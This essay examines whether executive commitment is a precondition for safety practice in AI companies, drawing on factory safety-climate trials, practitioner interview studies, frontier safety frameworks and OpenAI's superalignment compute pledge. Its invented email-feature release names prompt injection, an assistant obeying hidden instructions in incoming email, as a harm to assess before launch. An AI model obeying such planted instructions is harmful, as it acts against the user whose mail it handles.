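# Leadership commitment and safety practice in AI development teams

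## What leadership buy-in is and what it is expected to do

Leadership buy-in, in a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), is executives' commitment to safety work, shown by the money, staff and time they give it and the delays they accept for it. Some writers on responsible AI (the industry's name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability of AI products) treat it as the place to begin. Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2022), in a *State of AI Ethics Report* from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, list "getting leadership buy-in" among the actions for anyone building an AI ethics team. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025), a framework for health care organisations, says that executives create a "top-down culture of support" and that their commitment shows all staff that the organisation will pursue AI thoughtfully.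 This advice assumes that executive commitment has these effects, which could be wrong.

The claim matters because AI companies rely on safety processes, which are required steps meant to find or reduce harm, such as risk assessments, pre-release tests and incident reports. A team will follow such a step only if it has the time, knows how, and has some reason to accept the delay. Executives control a good part of this, though how much is open to dispute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, describes leadership commitment and incentives only as "often relevant" to how risk policies work in practice.

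### From idea to release

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a large model into planning, training and the period after deployment. In planning, the developer sets aside money and computing power and runs small experiments. The final training run then produces the model, which engineers test and adjust before users get it. A product team that adds a feature to an existing model usually has no training run, but it still goes from proposal to prototype to testing to launch, sometimes within weeks.

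Safety processes take time at every stage. A risk assessment belongs in planning, when the team works out which harms are plausible, what steps could lead to them, and what test result would be too dangerous to accept. During training, developers run evaluations, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat these tests because capabilities change along the way. Red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses, tends to happen late because it needs a working version. Before launch, somebody writes a model card, a short public account of how the developer trained and tested the model. Reviewers then examine the evidence in a release review and decide whether to let more users in. They may open access to a small group first. After launch, the team monitors the system and reports incidents.

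Campos and colleagues argue that developers can finish much of this work before the final training run, including risk modelling, setting danger thresholds and planning safeguards, and leave measurement and red-teaming for later. One reason they give is that work done well before launch is free of the commercial pressure to cut corners for a deadline. But *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI products, found that staff doing responsible AI work must often keep to timelines and budgets that model developers or feature teams have already set, which leaves them too little time for a meaningful evaluation.

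### Who decides

A board of directors oversees the chief executive and other senior managers, and rarely reviews individual features. The chief executive sets the company's priorities and settles disputes that people below cannot. Heads of research and of product decide which projects go ahead, who works on them and when they ship. Team managers plan each week's work to meet those dates. Safety staff advise, test and sometimes approve, and their power varies widely between companies.

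Some developers write the division down in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the chip maker NVIDIA's framework scores a model's risk from 1 to 5 and requires higher-level approval as the score rises. At the lowest levels, engineering teams only document their results. At level 4 the leader of the business unit must approve, and at level 5 an independent committee must. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recorded that OpenAI had an internal advisory group that reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but the company's leaders could decide without it. A committee of the board could review the leaders' decisions, and the board could reverse them. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell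 who had the final decision or a veto in the twelve frameworks they scored.

### What counts as buy-in

Employees, and outsiders with enough access, can observe buy-in. When leaders have bought in, the budget pays for evaluators and the computing time their tests need. Some people work mainly on safety, and they keep their jobs when the company cuts costs. Project plans include time for safety processes. Executives read the assessment before the release review and hold their favourite projects to the same rules as the others. The company sometimes delays a launch because a test is unfinished or its result was bad.

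Willingness to delay a launch is probably the most telling of these signs, since a rich company can pay for a safety team and still never delay a launch for its work. Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that leaders push back when responsible AI work costs money or holds up a launch. But a company without delays may still be committed, because a team that did its risk work during planning may never need to move a date.

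Buy-in also differs from awareness. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness (knowing that the issues exist and matter), knowledge (having the skills to deal with them) and attitudes (how much people value the principles against competing aims such as speed to market). An executive can be fully aware of the issues and still choose speed every time. Buy-in, as defined here, is closest to attitudes, but the evidence for it is what executives give up rather than what they report about themselves.

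Public statements are even weaker evidence of buy-in. Tone from the top means the priorities that senior managers convey by what they say and do, and public statements cover only what they say. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, 50% for tone from the top, among the better scores, partly because the company wrote in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. These findings are consistent because the scoring by design covers only what companies wrote, so a good score for tone does not establish buy-in.

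### The chain from executive to team

The belief that commitment at the top changes work at the bottom rests on a series of steps, which its supporters do not always spell out:

1. Executives give safety priority over speed, at least in some cases.
2. They put that priority into a charter, a written statement of the principles the company expects its teams to share.
3. Managers change schedules, staffing and targets to match.
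4. Team members learn how to carry out the safety processes.
5. Teams carry them out even when doing so makes them late.

Executives' commitment to safety can fail because it is insincere, or because they have a false picture of the risks. Campos and colleagues point out that managers at each level have an incentive to report good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information about a risk. Executives who would accept a delay for a serious problem won't do so if they never hear about it.

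A charter can be too general to guide decisions. If it lists safety and speed as values without ranking them, a manager can cite it to justify favoring either one. Researchers call it decoupling when a policy exists on paper but daily work doesn't change. Deng and colleagues trace decoupling through the earlier studies in their review, though they also see more companies turning principles into mandatory checks since then.

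Managers are the people most exposed to conflicting orders. A manager who is given a new safety requirement but must still meet the launch date set last quarter has to take time from other work, and often there is none to take. In several of the studies in the review, staff therefore did a surface-level check when they could have done a deeper one.

Failures in learning are harder to notice, because a badly run test still produces a result. Deng and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour in their models. They were using a safety tool, so a manager counting completed checks would have seen nothing wrong.

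A team may have the time and skill for the step and still skip it because of what its members expect will happen to them if they are late. Safety climate is what employees believe management actually rewards when safety conflicts with speed, and researchers usually measure it by survey. Safety culture is the wider term for the shared habits and assumptions that shape how an organisation treats danger. A single incident can lead employees to believe that management does not reward following the charter, for example when a colleague who held up a launch loses a promotion. Commitment also tends to weaken over time, even where every step once worked.

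### Three readings of "precondition"

People who call buy-in a precondition for safety practice could mean that it is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it helps. Different evidence would refute each of these claims.

Leadership buy-in is not necessary for all safety work. Before about 2023, according to Deng and colleagues, much fairness testing (checking whether a system treats social groups differently) began with individual advocates who had no formal process behind them. A more careful claim is that without buy-in, no team will follow safety processes routinely, including when they cause delay. Evidence of teams that kept to a process through serious delays while their executives were indifferent or opposed would refute this claim.

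The best places to search for such teams seem to be where laws or customers demand safety work, but practitioners in the reviewed studies used the threat of regulation to win support from their leaders. So where a law leads to better practice, it may have done so by producing buy-in rather than replacing it. A researcher would have to find out what executives did between the law's introduction and the change in practice.

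If the definition of buy-in includes accepting delay, then every safety process that held up a launch shows some buy-in, because somebody with authority let the date move. The claim that buy-in is necessary would then be true by definition, whatever companies actually do. To avoid this, a study has to measure commitment separately from the team's behaviour, for instance by the executives' budgets and their decisions on earlier releases.

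If buy-in is sufficient, teams will follow the processes wherever executives are committed. A clear counterexample would be a company whose executives paid for safety work and accepted delays, but whose teams skipped the steps or did them badly. Defenders of the claim could reply that the commitment was not genuine, which is another reason to define the measure of commitment in advance. Sufficiency is also a demanding claim because every step in the chain has to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that executives are committed and that each of the four later steps follows from the one before it 90% of the time. The whole chain then holds in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

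On the helpful reading, buy-in makes safety practice more likely, other things being equal. A single case can't refute this, but it would count against the reading if a good comparison found that teams under more committed executives followed the processes no more often than similar teams under less committed ones, or if an experiment changed what leaders did without changing how their teams behaved. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports an association in the expected direction from a study of product managers. That fits the reading but doesn't establish it, because a company's size and close regulation might explain both its committed leaders and its careful teams. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of this literature is better evidence of what practitioners believe about their leaders than of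 what leaders cause.

### An invented release

Suppose a company plans to launch a feature that lets its AI assistant read a customer's email and send replies. The sales staff have told customers that it will launch on Friday morning. Company rules require a three-day risk assessment of the finished version, and the engineers finish on Tuesday evening. The assessment would run from Wednesday through Friday, and the release review would follow on Monday. The feature could launch the following Tuesday at the earliest, assuming the assessors find no problems.

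The engineers can tell their manager on Tuesday that the dates do not fit, or preferably two weeks earlier, when the problem was already visible in the plan. They can also fill in the assessment form in an afternoon without mentioning the problem.

Their manager can ask for a later date, or take other work off two engineers so they can help the assessors. She can reduce the feature so that on Friday the assistant can summarise email but not send it, though the assessors would have to agree that the smaller version needs less testing. Or she can ask for an exception, a recorded permission to skip or postpone a required safety step.

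Safety staff can say which parts of the three days need the finished version. If they follow Campos and colleagues, they will have listed the likely harms weeks earlier, such as the assistant obeying hidden instructions in an incoming email, and only the testing will remain. They can also add a second assessor and refuse to approve a form that took an afternoon to complete.

The head of product can accept the delay until Tuesday and have the sales staff call the customers. He can grant the exception in his own name, set a deadline for finishing the assessment, and limit the launch to a few hundred employees until then. He can also tell the manager that the date stands and that he trusts her to find a way. This last answer breaks no rule and requires nothing of him, but the whole team will remember it at the next launch.

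The chief executive may never hear of the case. If she does, she can support the later date and make sure the head of product doesn't miss a bonus because of it, or she can overrule him. The board will not discuss one email feature, but it can ask every quarter how many products launched before their assessments were complete and who allowed it.

By the last week, however, most of the good options are gone. Buy-in would have mattered most during planning, as a decision to leave three days between the finished version and the launch. Somebody would then have had to defend those days each time the engineering work ran late.

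If the head of product accepts Tuesday and the assessors do their work, the case fits all three readings and doesn't help decide between them. If he refuses, but the team completes the assessment anyway because a large customer's contract requires it, the case counts against the claim that buy-in is necessary, unless the contract first changed an executive's mind. If he accepts the delay but nobody on the team knows how to test for hidden instructions, the three days will produce only a completed form, and the case counts against the claim that buy-in is sufficient.

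## What the evidence says about leaders and team behaviour

Researchers have measured leaders' effect on safety most carefully in factories, refineries and other physical workplaces, where they can count injuries and watch people work. Their trials provide good evidence about supervisors but much less about executives. Research on AI companies consists mostly of interviews. Many interviewees described leaders who withheld support, so this research has few examples of what committed leaders achieve.

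### How researchers measure safety climate

Safety climate research goes back to a 1980 paper by Dov Zohar. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) point out that almost every company has a policy that puts safety first, so employees learn little from the policy and judge management by what it does when safety and production conflict. In a 2004 study they cite, the choices supervisors made between safety and finishing the mission predicted how their workers rated the safety climate.

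A good questionnaire therefore asks about such conflicts. In *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, Zohar and Luria (2003) used ten statements about the worker's direct supervisor. Some concern what the supervisor does, such as praising a job done properly or taking safety suggestions seriously, and others concern what the supervisor expects. The score is lower if a worker agrees that under pressure the supervisor wants people to work faster, "rather than by the rules". Researchers usually average the scores within each group, because a climate is a view that colleagues share. At the oil refinery Zohar and Luria studied, the answers were reasonably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) between 0.74 and 0.79. Other questionnaires ask similar questions about top management.

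### What the correlations mean

Groups with a better safety climate tend to behave more safely and have fewer injuries. Zohar and Polachek cite four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) from 2009 to 2011, including those by Christian and colleagues and by Nahrgang and colleagues. By their account, safety climate, as measured by surveys about managers, was at least as closely related to safety performance and recorded injuries as any other known indicator of risk, including unguarded physical hazards. Zohar founded this field of research, but the judgement rests on other people's meta-analyses.

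The best available predictor can still be a modest one. Suppose that 100 work groups have a good climate and 100 have a poor one, and that half of the 200 groups have an injury during the year. With a correlation of −0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, 35 of the groups with a good climate would have an injury, compared with 65 of those with a poor one. If climate were the cause, a large company would prevent many injuries by improving it. But 70 groups would still be exceptions, since 35 with a good climate would have an injury and 35 with a poor climate would not.

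*An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* compares two levels of management. Among 17,627 firefighters in 275 US fire departments, each extra point on a scale of management commitment was associated with 2% lower odds of reporting an injury in the past year, and each extra point on a scale of supervisor support with 5% lower odds. The association was stronger for supervisors, the level closer to the firefighters, although a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. The results also changed between surveys. In a later wave, each extra point of management commitment was associated with 10% lower odds among volunteer departments.

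Correlations like these don't establish that managers prevent injuries. Firefighters in a department with few injuries have less reason to doubt their chief. People who are unhappy at work may rate management poorly and also remember more injuries. A well-funded department may have better equipment as well as more attentive managers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what managers do and see whether workers behave differently.

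### The supervisor trials

In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) reported a trial with line supervisors in one company. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers, at random times, to describe their latest exchange with their supervisor. Each week, the supervisors in 18 experimental groups learned what share of these exchanges had concerned safety. Section managers, one level above them, received the same figures and used them to tell the supervisors that safety was a high priority.

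*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, included only one randomised controlled trial on safety climate. In that trial, the share of exchanges about safety rose from 9% to about 58%. The rate of minor injuries in the experimental groups fell significantly and workers rated the safety climate higher, while nothing changed in 18 control groups.

Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method in three companies. One was the refinery, where the study covered 121 workers and 13 supervisors. They recorded normal behaviour for two months, gave feedback for three, and kept observing for another four. Researchers visited each work group twice a week. In half the groups, they gave workers a short form to report whether they had dealt with their supervisor in the past two hours and, if so, what about. In the other groups, an observer walked through with a checklist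 of up to seven behaviours, such as wearing safety glasses or cleaning up spilled oil.

Supervisors discussed their results with their section manager every two weeks. The manager told them how they ranked against the other supervisors, expressed approval or disapproval, and set a goal for the next two weeks. Senior managers also saw summaries, along with production figures to show that output had not suffered.

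In the refining section, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 50% by the end of the feedback period, then to about 70% during the follow-up. In canning and distribution, it rose from 25% to 40% and then to about 65%. Zohar and Luria also report significant changes in workers' safety behaviour. They take the continued rise after the feedback ended as a sign that management had changed its idea of a supervisor's job. But every supervisor at the refinery received feedback, so the study could only compare the groups with themselves a few months earlier. Other changes at the refinery during that time could have contributed to the results.

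Zohar and Polachek used a stricter design, randomly assigning supervisors to receive feedback or none. Each arm had 14 work groups, according to slides by Zohar (2014). Seven to nine workers per supervisor reported what their latest exchange with the supervisor had been about. Supervisors in the feedback arm then saw the answers as bar charts in two individual sessions six weeks apart.

The researchers wanted supervisors to discuss safety and production together. Supervisors treat safety as part of the work when they mention the safety rule that matters for the job under discussion, and as an extra when they talk about output and then add a general reminder to be careful.

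Climate, teamwork, perceived workload and safety audit scores improved in the groups whose supervisors received feedback, but not in the control groups. Two experts carried out the audits without knowing which groups were which. Workers' own reports of their safety behaviour, however, changed in both the feedback and control groups. Zohar attributes this to the project's methodology. The researchers' questions may have drawn the control workers' attention to safety, since they also had to report what their supervisors had said. The audits are better evidence here than the workers' reports.

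These trials are good evidence that a supervisor's everyday talk affects how people work, at least over several months. They are weaker evidence about executives, because none of them varied executives' commitment. Management had to give the researchers access, and in the 2002 and 2003 trials higher managers also took part, so the results don't show what effect the feedback would have had under managers who did not care. Zohar and Luria argued that the feedback would not have lasted, because supervisors are responsible for production and would focus on it again when work pressure rose. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

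The trials also come largely from one research group. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) listed eight studies that had tried to improve safety climate, three of them by Zohar and his co-authors. They noted that most of the eight had tried to change how supervisors dealt with employees. *Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors* reports that little is known about such interventions apart from the work of Zohar and colleagues.

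Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, measured safety climate for the whole organisation and for each work group. The two measures generally agreed, but organisational climate affected workers' behaviour only through the climate in their own group. If this holds elsewhere, executives influence safety behaviour through supervisors, and a message that supervisors ignore has little effect.

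### What people in AI companies report

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All worked on responsible AI in some form, in roles from engineering to law. Fourteen worked on it alone rather than in a team, and 11 did it outside their official job.

The interviewees most commonly described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially after disastrous press coverage. Some used the threat of bad press in meetings by asking what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out. Their employers most often judged them on work that brought in revenue, and volunteers had trouble fitting responsible AI into their performance reviews. In the terms of the factory studies, this is a poor climate, because people could see that the company rewarded other work.

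Interviewees in the study described supportive leaders mainly when asked about the ideal future, in which leaders would "understand, support, and engage deeply with responsible AI concerns". A few already worked in organisations with regular reviews or dedicated staff, but most were describing something they wanted. The interviews therefore provide a good deal of evidence about working without support, but little about how much difference support would make.

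Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies, released in August 2026, is much broader. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, in which researchers collected data from people working on AI in industry. They read and annotated every paper without help from generative AI, and grouped the findings into themes. All of the reviewers had published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are not outsiders to it.

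More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Researchers reported this in 2019 and were still reporting it in 2025, even though more companies now have specialist staff and formal processes. A few badly run companies probably don't explain such a consistent complaint.

The count records how many papers mention the problem, not how much safety work teams skipped because of it. Several papers may describe the same large companies. Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which practitioners lacked the necessary expertise or training. With only 161 papers in total, at least 81 must report both problems. When a team neither prioritises safety work nor has the skill for it, an interview study can't easily determine which of the two problems held it back.

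### Problems with the inference

Random assignment deals with reverse causation in the factory trials, at least for supervisors. The AI studies did not use random assignment, and Rakova and colleagues found cases where employees influenced leaders. In several organisations, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. In a few others, employees campaigned until leaders made responsible AI a priority for the whole company, which sometimes made money and staff easier to get. A researcher who arrived a year later would have found committed leaders and an active team, and might have concluded that the leaders' commitment came first. Influence could also run both ways, with employees persuading leaders, who then make the work easier.

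Self-report is a more serious problem in the AI studies than in the trials, where observers and auditors checked what workers did. Responsible AI staff depend on leaders for their budgets, so they have a reason to blame leaders when the work goes badly, though they may be right. Researchers have seldom asked executives, whom Deng and colleagues list among the groups that need more study. One exception they cite, a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these did not match the stages of AI development. Executives may blame the guidelines for problems that engineers blame on executives. Direct observation could help settle this, but only three of the 161 papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

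The samples are also narrow. Rakova and colleagues recruited participants through referrals from earlier ones, and 21 of the 26 lived in the United States. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for American participation across their 161 papers (130 papers in one passage, about 38% in another), but they found only nine papers with participants from Asia. Several studies of Asian practitioners described organisations that put innovation ahead of ethics, so results from American companies may not hold there. Most of the papers also concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study, and the question about executives matters most at these companies.

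The workplace results may also fail to transfer to AI, but part of the explanation for them probably applies. Zohar and Luria argue that people skip safety steps because the steps take effort or time immediately, while the only benefit is avoiding an unlikely accident. An engineer who skips a test before a launch is in much the same position, since usually nothing goes wrong and the launch is on time. A manager who values the test can give the engineer a reason to run it that experience alone would not.

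A factory worker who ignores a safety rule risks injuring himself, whereas the harm from a bad AI release usually falls on strangers. An observer can see whether a worker is wearing gloves, but can't easily see whether a tester has tried hard to break a model. Minor injuries are also common enough for researchers to detect a change within months. A dangerous AI failure might happen once in hundreds of releases, so a company with very poor practices could go years without one. Researchers would therefore have to measure the quality of the safety work itself, and they would still be assuming that better work prevents rare disasters.

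Evidence about rare disasters comes mainly from case histories. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from several of them. They note that the US Navy has lost only one submarine in an accident under SUBSAFE, its programme for assuring the quality of hulls. The Navy had left safety-critical work out of that submarine's overhaul to return it, the USS *Scorpion*, to service sooner. This fits the idea that leaders who put schedule first make accidents more likely. But one case can't establish it, and accident histories generally leave out organisations that took the same risks without having an accident.

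### Law, customers and employees

Executives may have little to do with some safety work. European practitioners in the reviewed studies were consistently more aware of responsible AI than practitioners elsewhere, and they often gave EU law as the reason. In other studies, teams put more effort into explaining their systems once customers asked for explanations. Employees can also pressure a company, as Google's did in 2018 when they protested against a military contract.

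Law is the strongest of these alternatives because it can compel a company to act even when its leaders would rather not. A few studies have examined finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. According to Deng and colleagues, organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or staff who knew how to do it, and the testing remained largely improvised.

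This evidence supports the case for leadership buy-in, because the law created a requirement on paper but the companies lacked the staff and support that executives control. The evidence is not conclusive, because the studies did not compare these companies with similar ones whose leaders did fund the work. Stricter enforcement might also have produced better testing without any change in executives' attitudes.

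Most risk management in the AI industry is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law. They report that 12 developers of the most capable models published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Where no law requires a test, someone inside the company has to decide to run it. This makes executives more important, but a company may also adopt a framework because its competitors have one or because its staff and customers expect it.

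### Why leaders cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn that "a safety culture is not an instrument to be deployed", so the trials don't necessarily mean that executives should order a better safety culture and have managers deliver it. They borrow the point from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that someone can install. They argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history, habits and distribution of power. It affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry out those actions.

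Their example is a junior pilot who overrides a senior one for safety reasons. A good culture makes that possible, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. If it debates this again each time, permission to speak up is much less useful.

In experiments, a person who plays devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent is not genuine or when the others see it as a formality. A company that appoints an official critic without giving that person information, protection and influence may look more careful without being any safer.

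The trials do not contradict this warning, because they changed safety climate, which is narrower than culture. Researchers set out to change how workers saw safety and succeeded within months by changing what supervisors talked about and, through that, what workers expected their supervisors to reward. The systematic review that includes Zohar's 2002 trial found no eligible study that had tried to modify safety culture. The trials suggest that a company can quickly change one part of how people see their work, but that review contains no evidence that it can replace the deeper habits and assumptions.

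Kroll and colleagues describe training that helped teams overcome hierarchy, and they say that organisations can encourage safer norms through policies, structures and incentives. But they warn against expecting a predictable result. An executive who decides in advance to accept a delay when a test fails can't be sure that her staff will believe she means it.

### What survives of "precondition"

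The evidence suggests that executive buy-in is not sufficient. In Zohar's 2002 trial, all 36 groups worked for the same company, whose management had agreed to a study of safety. Only 9% of exchanges concerned safety at the start, and the groups whose supervisors received no feedback did not change. Zohar and Luria (2005) also found that groups within a single organisation differed considerably because supervisors used their own discretion in applying formal procedures. Executive commitment can't explain differences between teams that have the same executives. The studies did not measure how committed these executives were, but if buy-in has to include making sure that every supervisor acts on it, it is far more than most people mean by the word.

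Whether leaders' buy-in is necessary remains an open question. The volunteers in the study by Rakova and colleagues worked without support from leaders, but their work was unrewarded and some risked their careers, so it was hardly a routine process that would survive repeated delays. Experience in regulated industries suggests, but does not prove, that routine testing needs resources from leaders.

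The evidence best supports the view that leadership commitment improves safety practice. Two randomised trials show that work becomes safer when supervisors give safety more attention, and the AI interviews are consistent with that result, though they could not establish it alone. The evidence for executives is indirect, because it depends on their ability to change what supervisors do. In an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a line supervisor is probably the engineering manager who runs the weekly planning meeting. If the factory results apply to AI companies, the manager's team will judge the company's priorities by what she says about an unfinished safety test shortly before launch, and executives will affect the outcome mainly by making it safe for her to recommend delaying the launch.

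## Obtaining a commitment that costs the company something

An engineering manager can safely recommend a delay only if the executives above her have agreed to accept the losses it causes. Somebody usually has to persuade them, and researchers know more about which arguments staff use than about which ones work. Deng and colleagues found four motivators in their 161 studies: reducing the effort that safety work takes, protecting long-term profit and reputation, meeting customer demand, and complying with present or future regulation. The list comes from practitioners, not from the executives they were trying to persuade.

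### The four motivators

A company can agree to a safety practice more easily when the practice takes less effort. Practitioners asked for tools that explain what a fairness measure captures, when it is appropriate and what to do about a bad result. They also wanted tools that fit their team's existing development and release steps. Academic tools often don't, because researchers tend to test them in isolation. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend adding new requirements to the workflows engineers already use. Engineers then resist the requirements less, and the team soon has evidence on whether they help, which it can use to argue for extending them.

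This is probably the easiest argument to win with, but because it is so easy to agree to, a yes shows little commitment. A head of product who approves a two-hour check may still refuse to delay a launch by two weeks.

Many practitioners told researchers that one of their main strategies with leaders was to argue that spending more on responsible AI work now increases long-term profit, because it keeps customers' trust, strengthens the brand and reduces later legal costs. This argument is likely to be weakest in startups, which may run out of money before the benefits arrive. Practitioners there described a struggle to survive that left little room for responsible AI work.

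Several of the studies caution against relying too much on the argument from profit. Some companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did not address the underlying harm. Others followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners in many studies thought that arguments from profit were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. This is probably because outsiders can see that a company ran a check but not how well it did so. A shallow test therefore helps a company's reputation nearly as much as a thorough one, and it costs less. However, the evidence is practitioners' opinion, and a company that responds only to profit might have done nothing without the argument.

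Customer demand led some teams to put more effort into explaining their systems. This is also a financial incentive, but it concerns a sale that is at stake now. A customer who has asked for explanations will probably notice if they are poor, so a token effort gains the company less. But customers ask only for what they can see and care about, and the people an AI system harms may not be customers.

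Regulation gives executives a reason to commit to safety work that doesn't depend on their own values or on the next sale. Staff present the work as a condition of operating in a regulated market. This argument is particularly effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments, and it can also work before a law is in force. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of scrutiny often led companies to write internal policies, create specialist roles and allocate money before enforcement began.

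### What executives can agree to

An executive persuaded by one of these arguments can respond with anything from mentioning safety in a speech to delaying a launch. The main forms of commitment differ in what the company gives up, how an outsider could verify them and how easily executives can reverse them.

| Form | Cost | How an outsider could verify it | How easily executives can withdraw it |
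|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Little at first, and some embarrassment if the company breaks it | By comparing it with later conduct, if it names something countable | Very easily, by reinterpreting it or never mentioning it again |
| Named accountable executive | Part of a senior person's time, and some of her colleagues' freedom if she can overrule them | The name is easy to check, but her authority shows only when she uses it | Easily, by reassigning her or leaving her out of decisions |
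| Fixed share of staff or computing power | The product work those people and machines would have done | Only through internal accounts or an auditor with access to them | Easily and quietly, at the next budget |
| Executive pay | Part of the executives' own income, but little to the company | Through published pay reports, if the company's shares trade on a stock exchange | The board can change the formula, but a listed company's shareholders may notice |
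| Accepted delay | Revenue, and perhaps a lead over competitors | Launch dates are public, but the reasons for them often are not | Not at all once it has happened, though it doesn't commit anyone to the next one |

The most expensive commitments are not the easiest to check. A delay can cost more than everything else in the table, but an outsider who sees a late launch can't tell whether a safety test or an ordinary software fault caused it, and the company has a reason to say it was the safety test. Pay tied to safety targets is easier to check, but it depends on whoever decides whether the targets have been met.

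These forms of commitment also depend on one another. A named executive with no budget can do little more than advise, and a share of computing power needs a senior person to defend it when product teams want the same machines. Gupta and colleagues write that leaders also give staff "air-cover" to experiment, which seems to mean protecting them while they try methods that may fail. This protection doesn't appear in the company's accounts, so only the staff can judge whether they have it.

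### OpenAI's announcement, line by line

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to long-term alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. The promise appeared in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), an announcement on OpenAI's website by Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Here, a line in the announcement counts as binding if somebody could later show that the company had not done what it promised, whether or not a court would enforce it.

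Sutskever and Leike begin by saying that the problem needs scientific and technical breakthroughs. This is a belief about research and does not commit the company to anything.

They then give themselves four years to solve it. Further down they call this a goal and admit they may not succeed, so missing the date would not break a promise.

Next they announce a new team that they will lead. Anyone could check that the team existed. But they set no minimum size and didn't say how long OpenAI would keep it, so the company could disband the team without contradicting this line, and did so in May 2024.

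OpenAI committed to "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where compute means computing power. The words "to date" limit the commitment to a share of what the company had secured by 5 July 2023, so later purchases would not increase the amount promised. But the announcement gives no figure in chips or hours, and "secured" could mean machines already running or could include contracts for future ones.

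The opening lines mention the team and the 20% together, which suggests that most of it would go to the team. In later lines, OpenAI spreads the 20% over four years, without a schedule, and says it is for solving the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expects many other teams to contribute. It could therefore argue that those teams' use of computing power counted towards the 20%.

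OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models and on misuse, bias and other risks. This narrows the pledge because, on a fair reading, the company could not count ordinary product safety towards the 20%.

The remaining lines, about sharing results widely and publishing more of the research plan, are intentions without dates.

How much a percentage pledge requires of a company depends heavily on what the percentage is taken of. Suppose, with made-up figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 1,000 units over the next four years because it kept buying more. The pledge as written would require 20 units, or 2% of what the company used, while a pledge of 20% of all the computing power it used would require 200.

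### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

Ten months later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got much less, through the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but by these accounts leaders routinely refused this team's requests. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the rest in the fourth year.

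All these sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. After resigning, Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a member of the team, who may also have been one of Kahn's sources.

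Five of Kahn's sources said that access became worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said that it had been a problem from the start. If the five are right, the commitment depended heavily on the standing of Sutskever, whom Kahn's sources described as the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over its allocation. The other source's account would mean that even a chief scientist could not get a public pledge into the budget.

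This reporting can't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because the pledge was in its first of four years and had no schedule. But if the accounts are accurate, executives were not treating the pledge as something they had to budget for, and the team could not plan research around computing power that might not arrive until 2027.

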